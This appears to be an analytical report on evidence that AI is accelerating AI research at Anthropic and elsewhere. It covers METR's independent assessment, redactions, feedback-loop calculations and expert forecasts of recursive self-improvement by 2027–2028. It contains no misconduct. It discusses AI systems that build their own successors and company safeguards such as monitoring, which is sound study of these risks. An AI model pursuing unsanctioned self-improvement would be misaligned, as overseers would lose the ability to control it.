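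The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for problems with the index, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

Much of the evidence comes from models the public has never used. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7, and the newer internal models raised the figure to 1.9.

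Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understate what its models could do, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Infobae also reports METR's concern that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal.

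METR then tried to work out what had caused the acceleration. It was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster. Anthropic was using more compute every year, but steady growth in compute can explain only a steady rise in scores. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration as of October 2026, perhaps about 80 per cent.

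METR presents this as a judgement. It relies partly on ruling out alternatives, so it is weaker if the list of alternatives is incomplete. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. If scores rose at a roughly constant rate for the whole year, the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That could happen, for example if a breakthrough brought most of its gains in the first few months, but it needs evidence.

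METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

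Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. This worry is reasonable, since any rival could use a list of the most useful ways to apply AI to research, but the redactions still mean that readers must take the 80 per cent figure largely on trust.

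There are some grounds for that trust. METR has its own staff and methods. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Because METR's team reported a larger effect than it expected, its expectations are less likely to have biased the finding.

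METR also looked for obstacles that might stop progress over the next twelve months and found no evidence of serious ones in algorithms, compute or data. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the eleven weeks.

### Whether AI has doubled the pace

Anthropic has set a warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years' progress in one. Before reaching it, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered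 it plausible that the true factor was above two.

METR read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 still estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. After the review came out, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold.

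These positions are closer than they look. A pace of 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9, and 80 per cent of that is 0.72. Without the added help from AI, the pace would have been about 1.18, so that help multiplied it by about 1.6 (1.9 divided by 1.18). On METR's central figures, then, the added help since October 2025 had not doubled the pace. But Anthropic's researchers already used AI before that date. If it made their work 1.25 times as fast then, it now makes their work almost exactly twice as fast in total. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on how much AI was helping in the earlier period, and in METR's trial from early 2025, AI slowed experienced developers down.

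The doubling also came without full automation. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advances mainly through people working with AI, and that few contributions so far have been fully autonomous. This matches the arithmetic on the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads. METR had already objected, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) of Anthropic's February report, that the company had overlooked how much research might accelerate before AI could do all of it.

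Future measurements will be harder to compare with these. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to soon. TechTrenches reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait fourteen days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. If a generation takes four months, this wait makes it about 12 per cent longer. TechTrenches objects that nobody outside the company can check the original schedule or the wait. If Anthropic's scores rise more slowly in 2027, these delays will be another possible explanation.

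### Naam's case and Patel's reply

Ramez Naam looked at the same companies in September and concluded that an explosion was not imminent. According to Noahpinion's summary, he argued that OpenAI's data show AI can automate only short stretches of research. He also argued that, because of diminishing returns, each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last, and faster progress will need exponentially more compute and money. He saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating.

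METR's report weakens Naam's last point, which was reasonable when he made it because the evidence was then inside Anthropic. The first point is still persuasive, because an agent that needs a person's help with most of its half-day tasks will need much more help with a six-month project, where one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. The point about diminishing returns needs an estimate of how quickly they diminish, because the loop can sustain itself even when returns are diminishing.

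Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research may change as suddenly as mathematics did. He argues that in every field where computers can check answers and AI can practise thousands of times, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He thinks AI research is such a field. If he is right, a record of weak contributions is poor evidence about the near future, since AI's record in mathematics also looked weak until shortly before it became excellent.

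He also expects the effect to be very large once AI matches the best human researchers. Current systems work about ten times as fast as people, and they can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times a normal working week. Each automated researcher could therefore do 40 to 50 times as much work as a person. Patel's figure is about 50. Automated engineers could also build tens of thousands of times more practice tasks for training new models. This is probably one of the areas of AI research where extra labour helps most, because each task takes a lot of programming but doesn't need its own full-size training run.

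Naam and Patel partly answer different questions. Patel describes what happens after AI equals the best researchers, and Naam argues that it is still far from doing so. Patel's comparison with mathematics is a good reason not to assume that today's failures will last long, although new training methods are harder to check than proofs. The 50-fold figure is also a count of hours worked, and an AI researcher that thinks ten times as fast will spend more of its time waiting for experiments.

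### The loop as a single number

Cunningham and colleagues provide the number that Naam's argument lacks. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the result is above 1:

Loop strength = return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per gain in efficiency

They set the return to research at 1, so each doubling of efficiency takes a doubling of cumulative research effort. They set the last quantity at 6.5 ECI points per natural-log unit of efficiency, so a 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points and a doubling adds about 4.5. The loop then sustains itself if each ECI point adds at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent, to research effort.

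For the actual gain, they take a fourfold uplift, which comes from what AI company staff reported about their own work, and spread it over the 16 ECI points since the launch of coding agents:

ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9 per cent per point

Loop strength ≈ 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

If a company's staff and stock of chips stay fixed, each doubling of its efficiency raises the ECI by 4.5 points, and the better AI makes its research effort about 1.5 times as large. The next doubling needs twice the effort. Provided none of the added effort is duplicated, it takes about a third longer than the last, so progress continues but slows down. This is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled, because Anthropic has not kept its staff and chips fixed. A sudden increase in AI's usefulness could also make its pace jump.

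The result depends heavily on the inputs. The table shows the loop strength for different values of the uplift and the return to research, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Uplift over 16 ECI points | Return of 0.6 | Return of 1 | Return of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 2 times | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 4 times | 0.34 | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| 8 times | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.52 |
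| 12 times | 0.61 | 1.01 | 1.82 |

With a return of 1, the loop would need a nearly twelvefold uplift to sustain itself, but with a return of 1.8, the reported fourfold uplift is just enough. If the staff overstated their speed by the same ratio as the developers in METR's first trial, the true uplift is about 2.7-fold, and the loop is too weak to sustain itself in every column, with strengths of about 0.24, 0.40 and 0.73.

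The return is uncertain because companies don't publish how fast their efficiency and research effort grow. Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in effort by weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending. If a company spends a third of its research budget on staff, who grow in number 2.5-fold a year, and the rest on experimental compute, which grows 3.3-fold, its effort grows about threefold a year. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from about threefold a year for pretraining, which would give a return of 1.0, to tenfold for all methods together, which would give a return of 2.1.

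The choice between those two estimates matters little to the strength of the loop. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, each doubling of efficiency must account for fewer of the ECI points that models have gained, so the 6.5 falls as the return rises and the two changes cancel out. The loop's strength then depends on how many ECI points better methods add each year relative to the growth in research effort, which is easier to measure than efficiency. A higher return therefore strengthens the loop only if it comes from slower growth in effort, or from methods that contributed more of the ECI gains than Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

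A more serious problem is that the calculation treats a fourfold uplift in people's work as a fourfold rise in all research effort, which also includes experimental compute. If staff account for a third of spending, the same weighting would turn a fourfold gain in their output into a 1.6-fold gain in total effort. That is about 3 per cent per ECI point, which lowers the loop strength to 0.19. Naam's estimate that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, so this one change brings the more worrying estimate roughly into line with the more reassuring one.

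Other considerations suggest that the loop is stronger. The 9 per cent gain per point is an average over 16 ECI points, and Cunningham and colleagues say the gain has been increasing. If the uplift was 1.5 after the first eight points and 4 after the next eight, the later points added about 13 per cent each, which makes the current loop strength 0.8. Anthropic's staff also reported a twelvefold uplift from the company's best internal model, three times what they reported for Mythos Preview. If that model is less than about seven ECI points ahead of Mythos Preview, their answers imply that the loop is above the threshold. However, METR considers those answers very weak evidence, and Anthropic has not published the model's score.

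## What experts and forecasters expect

Calculations of the feedback loop's strength range from far too weak to just strong enough for an intelligence explosion, so forecasters still rely heavily on judgement. Their forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different events. One forecaster may give a date for AI that can do AI research, another the chance that progress then speeds up, and a third a date for superintelligence.

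### Surveys and interviews

In the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the research project AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. It asked them about the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years. A majority put the chance that this argument was broadly correct at about even or better.

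The question assumes that AI already does nearly all research, so a researcher who expects that to happen in 2090 could still agree with the argument. It also covers technology in general, not just AI. Wording made a large difference elsewhere in the survey. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but not until 2116 for machines being able to take over every occupation, although the two events are nearly the same. Only about 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts invited took part.

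METR (2025) asked a narrower question in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", who had earned that title by making accurate predictions on other subjects. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines hardware and methods, so a model trained with twice the compute and twice the algorithmic efficiency has four times as much. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year, for example, it would have risen a millionfold in those six years, and it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to match that in two.

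The median answer was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters. METR then asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, but the experts' rose only to 20.5 per cent. The experts changed their answers more when asked to suppose that a panel had agreed AI could replace human researchers. In that case they thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

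The deadline probably explains part of this caution. A steady threefold acceleration would have had to start by the beginning of 2027 to fill a two-year period before 2029, and one that started later would have had to be faster. So someone who expected an explosion in 2030 should have given a low answer. The sample was also very small, and METR calls the results only suggestive. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and some participants seem to have understood the question differently from others.

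The two groups disagreed much more about consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18 per cent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration. The superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

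*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a later survey on when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success. The median expert gave this an even chance of happening by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The experts' median date for AGI, if it arrives before 2100, was 2050. People who expected an intelligence explosion soon after AI could reliably do a day's programming would probably have placed the two milestones much closer together.

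Interviews and workshops are better for learning why people disagree. Participants in a July 2025 CSET workshop disagreed about how likely extreme scenarios were, but CSET concluded that automated AI research could be a source of "major strategic surprise". Some observers regard AI's help with research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. A workshop like this can't show how common each view is, and neither can the 25 interviews that Field, Douglas and Krueger conducted.

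### Forecasts from inside the companies

In one of the most widely reported forecasts, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance at 60 per cent or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement (*Import AI 455*, May 2026). He gave 30 per cent for 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. ForkLog reports that if no system could do this by the end of 2028, he would conclude that current methods had some deficiency that people would need to overcome.

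He revised the forecast on 12 October. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) quotes him as now thinking it "more likely we'll see full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) become possible in 2027. He had previously favoured 2028. He could mean that the chance for 2027 is above 50 per cent, or only that 2027 is the most likely single year, which could be true even if he put its chance at 35 per cent.

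The two reasons Clark (2026) gave in *Import AI 476* were creative-seeming results in mathematics and a new benchmark, TasteVal. The benchmark concerns "research taste", the judgement researchers use to choose problems, design experiments and interpret results. According to Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026), each model proposed experiments for eight set problems, and the same coding agent ran them for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the reference result from 24 human experts with less than half the experimental compute. By this measure, the taste of the best models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

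If the result holds for real research, it weakens the argument that a shortage of chips for experiments will stop the loop. But the models did not have to choose which problems were worth studying, and the problems gave quick, easily checked results. Exame reports a second measure, the quality of the final result, which doubled only every 14.6 months. Clark's revision relies on the faster of the two trends.

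OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This goal may reflect what its managers think is achievable, but OpenAI hasn't given a probability of meeting it. GovAI mentions "tentative extrapolations" in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. This is a weaker condition than Clark's, because an AI that can complete such a project might still be unable to decide which project a company should start.

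### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, the small group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes more detailed forecasts than anyone at the AI companies. Its main milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their expected dates had become slightly earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster of the three, gave an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. On 10 November, after METR published its findings about Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development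 substantially. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

They tried several methods, with these results:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
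| Extend the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run their full model, keeping only cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share inputs. Several depend on METR's estimate for Anthropic, and others on Anthropic's reports or its staff's opinions of their own speed. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, as METR suspects it may have been, several of the dates are too early.

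Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's findings that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent. The February date also relies on keeping only the cases that match the 1.7 figure. This treats METR's estimate as exact, although METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

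Someone who believed the 4 per cent estimate should have changed their mind less. Suppose METR's result was ten times as likely to appear if the speed-up was that large as if it was smaller. The odds would then rise from 4:96 to 40:96, a probability of about 29 per cent. The result would have to be 24 times as likely to raise the probability to 50 per cent. Alternatively, the model may have been wrong and the 4 per cent always too low. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model but reached no firm conclusion, so it is a weak basis for a new date.

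Eli Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that one arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying, though not as a settled forecast, that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The article reports that most people in the AI safety community still think the most extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away.

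### Why automation need not mean an explosion

An intelligence explosion requires AI research to be automated, progress to speed up afterward, and the gains to extend beyond AI research. Forecasts of automated AI research alone are often reported as forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

Clark's original 60 per cent applies only to AI that could build its successor. Forethought gave about a 50 per cent chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself. If both figures are right, and Forethought's applies to the AI systems of 2028, the chance of both automation by then and a self-sustaining software loop is about 30 per cent. If there is also an even chance that the gains spread to most other intellectual work, the chance of all three is about 15 per cent. A shorter burst of progress would not need a self-sustaining loop, so the chance of an intelligence explosion in GovAI's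 sense could be higher.

Karthik Tadepalli, who had largely endorsed METR's findings, objected to the November forecasts on similar grounds. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's report is evidence only about automating AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence to arrive late accept that AI will become very good at AI research, but doubt that it can then master other fields quickly, because it will lack data from them. METR did not study that step, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds about it.

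This seems correct, though the step would be easier if a superhuman AI researcher found methods that need much less data. Nobody has evidence of how long that would take, so the AI Futures forecast for all white-collar work deserves less confidence than its forecast for AI research.

Tadepalli also thinks growth in experimental compute probably helped Anthropic accelerate. METR had found only that *training* compute was not growing faster. If a company progresses faster because it can afford more experiments, it may slow down again when spending levels off, no matter how much of its code AI writes.

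### Track records and interests

Forecasters have recently erred in both directions. METR's team and Ryan Greenblatt both expected less acceleration than METR found at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project's dates moved later, then earlier. By the time *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's April model had. Most of that shift came from changes to the model rather than from new evidence. A year later, one report moved the group's dates earlier.

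Forecasters should respond to evidence, so these revisions don't discredit them. But a forecast for a particular month is mostly illustrative when a change in modelling can move the date by several years.

It is unclear whether the *AI 2027* scenario is too fast or too slow. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's speedup of progress is about five months ahead of the scenario. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the scenario with OpenAI's records of its agents' work. He finds that the length of task the agents complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicts. Both could be right, because METR measured Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, while Naam's data cover messier work at OpenAI. If messy work is what holds back AI research, the November forecasts are too early.

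Company staff know things that outsiders don't, but they also have money and reputations at stake. Clark (2026) is open about this in *Import AI 477*. In the introduction to a speech he gave at an International Monetary Fund meeting, he described himself as both a narrator of AI progress and one of the people causing it. Hyperdimensional reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in an amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration. The statement is hard to interpret because a company about to sell shares benefits from seeming to be ahead, but also has legal reasons to disclose a risk it takes seriously.

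People who work for AI companies don't all believe the same things. Hyperdimensional names David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind among those who doubted METR's results. The doubters pointed to the missing data, or to the fact that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

The alarmed forecasters outside the companies are not fully independent of one another either. Mother Jones describes them as a small world; Cotra, for example, is married to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who has issued some of the starkest warnings. People who read the same reports and discuss them with each other can all be right, but if ten of them change their minds in the same fortnight, that is much weaker evidence than ten separate investigations would be.
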